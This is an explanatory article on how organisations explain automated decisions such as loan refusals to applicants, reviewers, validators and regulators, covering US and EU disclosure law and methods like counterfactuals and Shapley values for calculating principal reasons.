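# Explaining AI decisions to users: interface design and the limits it sets on model choice

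## What does it mean to explain an automated decision?

An explanation of an automated decision is an account of why a computer system produced a particular result, for people who must act on that result or are affected by it. Lenders, insurers, employers, hospitals and security teams use statistical models to make decisions or to advise the staff who make them. Some of these systems are trust-critical, meaning that a wrong decision can seriously harm someone, so people need grounds for trusting or challenging it. Showing the reasons for such a decision takes deliberate design, and the reasons a company has to show can limit which models it may use.

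Consumer credit has the most developed rules and methods, so a refused loan is a convenient first example. Suppose a lender scores applications with a model that has three inputs, or *features*: missed payments, card balances as a share of card limits, and income. Every applicant starts with 600 points and needs at least 560 to pass. One applicant has two missed payments, which lower her score by 20 points each. Her card balances are 85% of their limits, which subtracts another 35 points, and her income adds 15. Her total is 540, so the lender turns her down.

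### Four people, four questions

The applicant is the affected person, the one the decision is about. She wants to know why the lender refused her, and probably what she can do about it. An underwriter at the lender can overrule the score, so he is a reviewer, a professional who sees the model's output and decides whether to follow it. He needs to judge whether 540 is a fair score for this applicant, or whether he knows something about her that the model's three features leave out.

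The lender also has a validator, who is independent of the developers and tests whether the model and its explanations are sound. She wants to know whether 20 points per missed payment holds up across thousands of borrowers, so this one application hardly matters to her. The regulator wants to know whether the lender treats applicants lawfully and can prove it, which depends on the lender's staff and procedures as well as the model.

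Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that anyone who calls a system interpretable must say who has to interpret it. They distinguished six roles, including that of past borrowers whose records were used to build the model. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), identifies four audiences in European law: data science teams, the people who operate a system, the people its decisions affect, and the regulators, judges and auditors who examine it afterwards. A validator combines the technical work of a data science team with something like an auditor's independence.

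These audiences can disagree about which information is relevant. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. They asked which of ten kinds of information a supervisor needs, from the reasons for a particular outcome to the names of the people accountable for the system. The supervisors wanted all ten, whether the system handled consumer credit, credit risk or money laundering. The banks were split; for consumer credit, one marked all ten as relevant, while another marked six and left out the reasons for a particular outcome. The sample is small, and the bankers may have known the law less well than the supervisors did. Kuiper and colleagues also suggest that the bankers mostly had the model in mind, while the supervisors were thinking of both the model and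 the organisation running it.

### One decision or the whole model

A *local* explanation covers one result, such as "You lost 40 points for two missed payments." A *global* explanation describes the whole model: which features it uses, how many points each value earns, and how often it goes wrong. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, matches global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers.

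Reviewers tend to need both an overview of the system and the reasoning behind a particular decision, at different times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor with a tool that estimates patients' risks. The doctor wants an overview while learning to use the tool, and the reasoning about a particular patient when that patient is in the room. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* reports what radiologists wanted to know before trusting a system that predicts the course of a cancer. They asked how it compared with human experts, what data its developers had trained it on, and whether it had information that they lacked, none of which they could learn from a list of the features behind one prediction.

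Sometimes the useful explanation compares one model with another. Jung and Bracke (2019) point out that a bank manager who takes over new credit software may want to know how it differs from the old, simpler version. In their mortgage example, the main drivers of default risk were much the same in both models, apart from a few features such as the interest rate.

### Where the reasons come from

The points system above is an *inherently interpretable model*, meaning that its own structure shows how each feature affects the result. Anyone with the table of points can redo the applicant's sum. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of if-then questions, is also inherently interpretable.

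Now suppose the lender replaces the points with a neural network, in which thousands of numerical weights combine the same three features. The network has no entry reading "missed payment: minus 20", so the lender needs a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces after the model is built. For instance, a program could run the network repeatedly on copies of the application, lowering the card balances a little each time, until the refusal turns into an approval at, say, 45% of the limits. The lender can then tell the applicant that she would have been approved with balances at 45% of her limits. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change, and the program finds it without examining the network's weights. Other post hoc methods produce a *feature attribution*, which assigns each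 feature a positive or negative contribution to one output.

(The vocabulary is unsettled. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside, and they note that the US standards institute NIST has it the other way round.)

Unlike the points system, post hoc methods can give an explanation that is wrong about the model. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They show how much the two can differ with an invented text classifier that comes with highlighted words as its explanation. The highlights fall on random meaningful words when the classifier is right and on random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would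 soon do better with the highlights than without, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful. Asking people whether the explanation looks right doesn't help either, since anyone who could check it against the model's workings wouldn't need it. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. A lender can reasonably aim for an explanation that is faithful enough for a given use and a given range of cases.

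They also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Attention mechanisms, which give some words more weight than others in a language-processing network, were thought to be inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on this. The points system clearly fits the description because the points are the whole calculation. It would be harder to interpret if one of its three features were a score from another company's opaque model.

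### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Even if the applicant receives a perfectly faithful account of her 540 points, she may still ask why a missed payment should take away 20 points. She is then asking for a justification, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines as an account of why a decision is good, whether or not it describes how the system reached it. A justification might cite repayment records showing that borrowers with missed payments default more often, and evidence that the applicant's own record is accurate.

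Some philosophers think that people who ask for an explanation really want a justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing an algorithm's inner workings than on understanding why its decision is correct. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) likewise argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need its rationale as well as a transparent system. The case for justification is strongest with features that predict well for no obvious reason, such as CERRE's examples of browser type and typing speed. An applicant who learns that her browser lowered her score has a true explanation but no reason to accept the refusal.

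A justification can also be dangerous if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. A lender could cite an applicant's missed payments when the network had in fact relied on her browser. The missed payments would be real and a sound reason for refusal, but she would never learn what to object to. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that whoever picks the explanation can use that choice to discourage people from questioning a decision. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal therefore needs a faithful account of what counted against her, and then a justification for counting it.

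### What an explanation is for

Four purposes for explaining a decision come up often, and all of them can apply to the refused loan. The law backs some of them, to a degree that varies by country and sector.

*Recourse* is what a person can change to get a better decision in future. If card balances below half their limits lose no points, the applicant can reach 575 points by paying hers down. *Contestability* is her ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. If one of the missed payments was her bank's mistake, correcting the record gives her 560 points, which is a pass, without any change in her habits. For recourse, she needs to know which feature she can change. To contest the decision, she needs to see the data the lender used, so that she can find the error, and she needs someone with the authority to reverse the refusal.

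The reviewer's goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An explanation serves this goal only if it helps the underwriter tell good scores from bad ones, and it undermines the goal if it makes every score look sensible. *Audit* means checking afterwards what the model did and whether it should have done so, which requires records that an outsider can follow. CERRE derives a similar list from European law and adds the transparency of public administration, which is a duty of governments more than of private lenders.

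One text rarely serves all four purposes. Part of the difficulty is length, since whatever makes an explanation short enough for an applicant also removes detail that a validator needs. Time matters too. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud system that scores about 4.2 million card and account transactions a day and blocks suspicious ones automatically, with at most 200 milliseconds for the score and its explanation together. Its compliance officers need tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct any single block. Its analysts need to see the features behind a flag quickly, so that they can release payments the system should have let through. (There are plenty of those: at the system's precision of 0.71, some 29% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.)

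Interests also conflict. A lender may fear that applicants who understand the model will game it, for example by moving borrowed money into an account for the week of the application. One of the Dutch banks in the study by Kuiper and colleagues had the same worry about its own staff, so it kept the details of a mortgage model from the employees who used its traffic-light ratings. The seriousness of the risk depends on which features the model uses. Borrowed money raises an applicant's bank balance without making her more likely to repay, but if she "games" the points system by paying down her credit cards, she has done what the lender wanted. *Transparency and Accountability* makes this point about models whose features have a real causal link to the outcome.

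Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, used data on credit lines secured on borrowers' homes to try to serve every audience at once. They found no existing method that did this, and they built something separate for each audience. Lenders got a feature attribution for every prediction, and regulators got stress tests showing how the model behaves in extreme conditions. Applicants got counterfactual suggestions, which the method produced for 99% of the people in the test data. Data scientists got a summary of the data in one or two simple rules, which accounted for 70% to 72% of it. Davis and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

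### From printed rules to learned models

Explaining automated decisions was a smaller problem when researchers took it up in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules people had written. Such a program could explain a decision by printing the rules it had applied. Many machine learning models have no such rules to print. The developer supplies examples, and training sets the model's weights, which mean nothing to a person reading them directly. Researchers developed post hoc methods to explain these models, but for some time these mostly helped the developers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that organisations used local explanations overwhelmingly to help their own engineers check models before release, and seldom showed the explanations to the people affected by the decisions.

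Designers who do want to reach those people can start from their questions. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) matched typical questions to explanation methods and tried the result out in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. They matched "Why this result?" to feature attribution, for instance, and "How could I get a different one?" to counterfactuals. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to state whom an explanation is for and which decision it should support. A company with a trust-critical product that follows this advice has to settle who needs to know what, then which reasons would meet that need, and only then which models can supply those reasons.

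## What must organisations tell people about automated decisions?

For some decisions, the law already specifies who needs to know what. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its main reasons. In the European Union, a person can ask how a company turned her data into a score, and a loan applicant can also ask for a person to review the decision. US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, provided that doctors can check the basis for its advice.

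Each of these laws can limit a company's choice of model without banning any type, because it requires the company to provide something, such as an accurate list of reasons, that some models may be unable to produce. How strict the limit is depends on how specific the reasons must be and who receives them.

### The right to reasons in US credit

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later, Congress added other grounds, including race, religion and age, and gave refused applicants a right to the lender's specific reasons. Lenders find it harder to hide discrimination when they must write down their reasons, and applicants who read those reasons can correct a mistake or improve their finances.

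The right arises when a lender takes *adverse action*. The U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* defines this as refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing credit arrangement, or declining to lend substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. It excludes some cases, such as refusing further credit to a borrower who is already behind on the same account.

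The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains Regulation B, which contains the details. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. In an adverse action notice, the lender can either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask and the lender has another 30 to answer, so a slow exchange can take four months. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally. A business applicant with more than $1 million in annual revenue gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

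Under Regulation B, the lender must give specific principal reasons for its decision. It must tell the applicant with 540 points which factors lowered her score. It is not enough to write, "You did not reach our minimum score of 560," or to cite its internal policies.

The reasons must also be accurate. According to the CFPB's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, they must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

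The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the CFPB's example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A lawful notice to the applicant with 540 points could therefore list only "missed payments" and "card balances compared with limits". She would not learn that each missed payment took 20 points off her score, or that she would lose none for balances below half of her limits. She could still check her payment record and discover her bank's mistake, so the notice gives her a starting point for contesting the decision. It is less useful for recourse, because she would know which habits to change but not by how much.

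A lender has some freedom in picking the principal reasons. It may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and cite the factors on which she falls furthest behind. Other methods are acceptable if they give much the same results. A factor can be a principal reason even if it raised the applicant's score. Her income added 15 points, but if people who just passed typically gained 40, she is 25 points behind them on income, and the notice may need to cite it.

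Many lenders combine a score with human judgement, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from the stage at which the application failed. If it failed on the score alone, the reasons must be factors in the score. If it passed that stage and an underwriter then refused it because of something in the applicant's file, the reasons must be what the underwriter reviewed. Some lenders send applications with borderline scores to an underwriter, and if the underwriter refuses one, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. So adding a human reviewer doesn't excuse a lender from explaining an opaque model.

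### When the data come from another company

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies to anyone who takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a *consumer report*, a file on a person from a company such as a credit bureau. Lenders, employers, landlords and insurers all use these reports. Section 1681m of the U.S. Code requires the user of the report to tell the person about the action, name the company that supplied the report, and explain her rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. If a credit score played a part, she must also receive the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance, or up to five if one is the number of recent inquiries into her credit file.

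A lender can't simply reuse the key factors as its ECOA reasons, because they explain the bureau's score and not the lender's decision, which may also depend on the applicant's income or the size of the loan. If overdue debts on her credit report led to the refusal, the CFPB's commentary requires the lender to cite them as a reason, not just say that it used a credit report.

The source of a record also affects how much a person can find out. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If the history came from a consumer report, the lender has to identify the company that supplied it. If the lender got it directly from a landlord, the FCRA requires the lender to disclose only the nature of the information, and only after the applicant asks in writing.

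Fewer of these duties apply when the decision isn't about credit. ECOA covers only creditors. A US employer that rejects a candidate based on its own hiring model's score, without using a consumer report, doesn't have to give her a list of reasons under either Act. A loan applicant rejected by nearly identical software would have a federal right to know why.

### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

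Regulation B developed alongside points-based scorecards. The CFPB addressed more complex models in May 2022 with Circular 2022-03. It said that a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that complexity is no defence. In a footnote, the agency added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders relying on them would have to validate the approximation, which might be impossible with less interpretable models.

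The CFPB provides sample forms for notices, with a checklist of common reasons, but under Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2024) lenders may not simply tick the nearest one. If an algorithm refuses someone because of his profession, for instance, "insufficient projected income" would probably not do, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because it predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. In a similar case in 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

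On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Its official notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives only general grounds. The agency wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its enforcement. The agency did not criticise the reasoning of either circular, and it said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

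Withdrawing the circulars did not change lenders' legal duties, because the circulars were policy statements and never bound lenders. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) pointed out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations all stayed the same, and argued that courts may still find the withdrawn reasoning persuasive. NCLC campaigns for borrowers, so one might discount its optimism about the courts, but its account of the texts is easy to confirm. The commentary on Regulation B, which the CFPB did not withdraw, contains both the ban on inaccurate reasons and the example of the car's age.

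The withdrawal did change how likely the CFPB itself was to pursue a lender. But other federal agencies and state officials also enforce consumer finance law, and borrowers can sue under ECOA. A lender that took the withdrawal as permission to adopt a model it couldn't explain would risk a court or a later CFPB director adopting the circulars' interpretation of the regulation.

The CFPB has since changed Regulation B, though not the part about reasons. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and changed the provisions on discouraging applicants, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and *disparate impact*, which is harm to a protected group from a practice not intended to discriminate. The CFPB now interprets ECOA as not prohibiting disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation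 B* strongly objects to all three changes and lists adverse action notices among the parts the rule did not change.

The rule faces lawsuits in two courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

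Adverse action notices can't make up for the loss of disparate impact claims, because each notice covers only one refusal. If a neutral-looking feature shuts out far more people from one group than another, each person refused may receive an accurate notice, but only someone who compares many applicants will see the pattern. Disparate impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, and under some states' laws.

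### The EU: how a company used your data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes the automation necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In each case, the company must also protect the person's interests, usually by letting them contest the result. Article 15 also gives people the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers argued for years about whether that meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

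The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer's finances as too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency resisted, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled against the agency, but the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the agency had already disclosed enough. The customer went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

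The Court held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A general leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough, because it would not address her data. Handing over a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not satisfy the duty either, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The company must provide this explanation even if the calculation is complex.

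The Court then suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient for the agency to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The applicant with 540 points, for example, could be told that she would have passed with card balances at 45% of her limits. That would tell her more than the phrase "card balances compared with limits", which is all that Regulation B requires on the point. But this was only a suggestion to a national court, and a single counterfactual may not be enough, because she also has to understand which data the company used. The decision could have depended on ten features even if changing one was enough to reverse it.

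The Court held that a company that considers part of an explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. Secrecy can therefore reduce what the applicant receives, but the company must still have an explanation to give the authority or court.

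The customer's claim was against the credit agency, although the phone operator had turned the customer down. The Court had laid the legal basis for such a claim in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the decision was the bank's. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

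Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants would be left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it had not formally made. A supplier of scores can thus owe explanations to people who have never been its customers. Whether a bank draws strongly on a score is a question of fact. A bank whose underwriters often depart from the score has a better case for calling the decision human than one whose underwriters almost always follow it.

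### Newer EU duties for lenders and employers

The GDPR's limit to solely automated decisions matters less for loans than it used to. Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an underwriter makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask a human to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay and, if the assessment was automated, say so and explain how to contest it.

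EU countries had to pass laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, so these rights are new. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000. Article 18 bars lenders from using social networks as a source of information about creditworthiness. Lenders can still use any type of model under this rule, as long as they train and run it without such data.

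Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring, recruitment, and pricing life and health insurance. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The credit scoring category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a customer whose bank blocks a suspicious payment would have to rely on other law for an explanation.

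Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little to the directive and the GDPR for a loan applicant. It matters more in hiring, where a recruiter often reads a model's ranking and then chooses a candidate herself. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not cover that choice, but Article 86 can, because it requires only that the decision be based on the system's output.

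Under the AI Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring. The proposal did not name Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But the chapter it would postpone contains the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until that rule takes effect. Any company relying on the later date would be wise to check the amended text of the Act and take advice on this point.

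### Colorado: the data behind a refusal

Colorado's amended AI law takes a different approach from ECOA. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks must clearly disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show a customer all the data the AI used to refuse her a loan or a new account, and let her correct any errors.

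A list of inputs could be more useful than an adverse action notice for contesting a decision, because a notice limited to principal reasons can miss an error in the fifth-ranked factor. The applicant with 540 points would see every missed payment on the lender's record, including the one that was her bank's mistake. The list may be less useful for recourse, because it doesn't show which inputs mattered. She could probably guess if there were three features, but a model that uses several hundred would produce a long printout in which the important items were hard to find. A Colorado applicant will therefore still need the federal notice to identify the principal reasons.

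### Clinical software: explaining to the doctor

Under US medical device law, the explanation that matters is the one given to the health professional who uses the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart monitor traces. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, which excludes software that advises patients directly. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

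The FDA's guidance on these tests, revised in January 2026, describes what a developer should provide for this independent review. The clinician should get a plain-language account of the software's purpose, the patients it suits, the inputs it needs, its logic or methods, the data its developers relied on and the results of clinical testing. She should also see the relevant information about her patient and be told what is missing. This information combines global and local explanation, and includes more than a feature attribution would provide.

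The FDA does not expect that clinicians will review the basis of a recommendation they must act on at once, so software for emergencies is likely to fail the test however well the developer documents it. The 2026 revision relaxed the guidance on software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests.

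A developer whose model fails the review test can still sell it as a regulated device, with whatever evidence of safety and effectiveness the FDA requires for its level of risk. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, though most of them read medical images and so could not use the exemption anyway. In medicine, a company can therefore, in effect, substitute evidence that its software works for an explanation that a doctor can check. US credit law doesn't let a lender avoid giving reasons by proving that its model predicts defaults well.

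### Do any of these laws rule out a model?

ECOA's rule on age comes closer than anything else in these laws to regulating a model's form. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but it may not count an elderly applicant's age against her. If the system is a table of points, the lender can check this by reading one row. In a neural network that uses age, the effect of age could depend on everything else in the application, so the lender would have to build the restriction into the model or test for violations.

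Otherwise the model matters only because it affects what the company can say about its results. A lender may use a neural network under Regulation B if it can accurately identify the principal reasons for its decision. It could fail because its post hoc method picks out the wrong features, or because it can't honestly describe the right one in specific terms. Suppose a network condenses a year of card transactions into a single number, and nobody at the lender can tell what a high value means. Giving "transaction pattern" as the reason would be accurate, but probably too vague to count as specific.

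The laws differ considerably in what they require of a model. Any company that records its model's inputs can meet Colorado's duty to show the data. The EU Court's standard is harder to meet because it concerns how the company used the data. But if a national court accepts the Court's counterfactual suggestion, a lender could produce much of the required explanation by rerunning an opaque model on altered applications. Regulation B's requirement to give accurate principal reasons may be harder to meet with an opaque model than the EU standard, though it looks less demanding, because the lender has to know which features contributed most and can't rely on finding one change that would have reversed the decision.

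None of these laws sets a numerical standard for the accuracy of an explanation. A lender with a complex model therefore has to judge for itself whether its method of calculating reasons is good enough, and be ready to defend that judgement to a regulator or a court.

| Law | Who is owed an explanation | What they are owed | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | Applicants and borrowers facing adverse action on credit | Specific, accurate principal reasons | Notice within 30 days of a completed application; if reasons are not included, within 30 days of a request | In force |
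| FCRA (US) | People facing adverse action based on a consumer report | The supplier's name, rights to a copy and to dispute errors, and any credit score used, with its key factors | With notice of the action | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | People subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | On request, normally within one month | In force |
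| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (EU) | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing | An explanation, a chance to respond and a human review | On request; notice of a rejection without delay | National laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | People harmed by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request | 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted; affected by the proposed postponement |
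| Colorado's amended AI law (US) | Bank customers, among others | Disclosure of AI use, the data behind a refusal and a way to correct it | When AI affects a decision, and after a refusal | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Cures Act exemption (US) | Health professionals using advisory software | The basis of each recommendation, as a condition of escaping device regulation | In time to review it before acting | In force; FDA guidance revised in January 2026 |

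## How are reasons calculated from a model?

Regulation B requires a lender to give its principal reasons for a refusal but does not specify how to calculate them. In most methods, the lender chooses a person or group to compare the applicant with, measures the gap between their scores, and divides that gap among the features. With a points-based scorecard, anyone can do this division by hand. When features interact, the gap can be divided in several defensible ways, which can produce different reasons on the notice.

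### Scorecards

A second lender's scorecard subtracts 1 point for every percentage point of available credit in use, subtracts 30 for every recent missed payment, and adds 2 for every year of credit history. An applicant is using 80% of her credit, has missed one payment recently and has three years of history. To find out what counted against her, the lender compares her with a *reference population*, in this case approved borrowers. It multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between her value and the group's average. Approved borrowers use 25% of their credit on average, so her credit use contributes −1 × (80 − 25), or −55 points.

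| Feature | Applicant | Approved borrowers | Contribution | All applicants | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in use | 80% | 25% | −55 | 60% | −20 |
| Recent missed payments | 1 | 0.1 | −27 | 0.3 | −21 |
| Years of history | 3 | 12 | −18 | 4 | −2 |
| Total | | | −100 | | −43 |

The contributions add up exactly to the gap between her score and the average, which is 100 points below the average approved borrower and 43 below the average applicant. Her main problem depends on the comparison group, even though her record and the scorecard stay the same. It is credit use when she is compared with approved borrowers, but the missed payment matters slightly more when she is compared with all applicants. Her short history then matters very little, because the average applicant's is nearly as short.

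Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that the method also works for any model that adds up separate effects, even if the effects are curved. If the penalty for credit use rises slowly up to 50% and steeply afterwards, the lender reads the penalties at 80% and 25% from the curve and subtracts the second from the first.

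### The choice of reference population

Lenders use different references, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit research organisation FinRegLab developed in discussions with banks. Many use approved applicants, and some use everyone who applies. Others measure how far the applicant fell below the highest possible score, so they don't have to change the reference whenever they move the pass mark. Against an ideal record of no credit in use, no missed payments and 30 years of history, the applicant's contributions would be −80, −30 and −54, so her short history would move up to second place.

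Every explanation method compares the applicant with some reference, stated or not, and FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* warn that the choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of method. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the pass mark. A notice should show a refused applicant where she fell short of qualifying, and a comparison with people far above the pass mark also includes shortfalls she could have had and still passed.

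When a refused applicant is compared with people who only just passed, the main reason given for the refusal can depend on which of those people are used. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, trained a model on simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 people who had only just passed. One group was drawn at random, and the other contained the people whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. The leading reason differed between the two comparisons for 32% of applicants.

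One of them had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit. The random group was also using 53% on average, so credit use contributed almost nothing to the gap, and her overdue account was the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they were using only 27% of their credit, so credit use was the leading reason in that comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change in reasons was unusually large. Both comparisons are fair, but the first shows how she differs from people who passed in general, and the second how she differs from those who passed with a record like hers.

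Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov could also calculate reasons from the true formula for default risk. Using this formula instead of their trained model changed the leading reason for only about 7% of applicants. In this experiment, the choice of comparison group affected the notices more than four times as often as the model's errors did.

### Shapley values

Multiplying each feature's weight by its distance from the reference value no longer works when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a model calculates a risk score from two features, a missed payment (A) and a short credit history (B), and B affects the score only when there is also a missed payment. The score is 0 when both features are at their reference values. Changing only A to the applicant's value raises the score to 10, changing only B leaves it at 0, and changing both raises it to 40.

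The lender has to divide 40 between them. If it adds A first, A gets 10 and B gets the remaining 30. If it adds B first, B gets nothing and A gets 40. The *Shapley value* averages a feature's effect over every order in which features could be added, so A gets 25 and B gets 15. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share out the gains of a cooperative game among the players. For feature i, the formula is:

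φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in the group. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to the group. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, each of these fractions is ½, so A gets ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 0) = 25.

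The values always sum to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output, here 40. For a scorecard, where order makes no difference, each value is weight times distance. But an exact sum is not evidence that the lender chose a sensible reference, because the values would also add up for a poor one.

Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed this calculation for adverse action notices, with a single approved profile as the reference. It only requires running the model repeatedly, but the number of runs doubles with each added feature, from four for two features to eight for three. Sudjianto and Burakov needed 64 runs per comparison for six groups of features. For 300 separate features, the number of runs would have 91 digits, so lenders whose models have many features have to use shortcuts.

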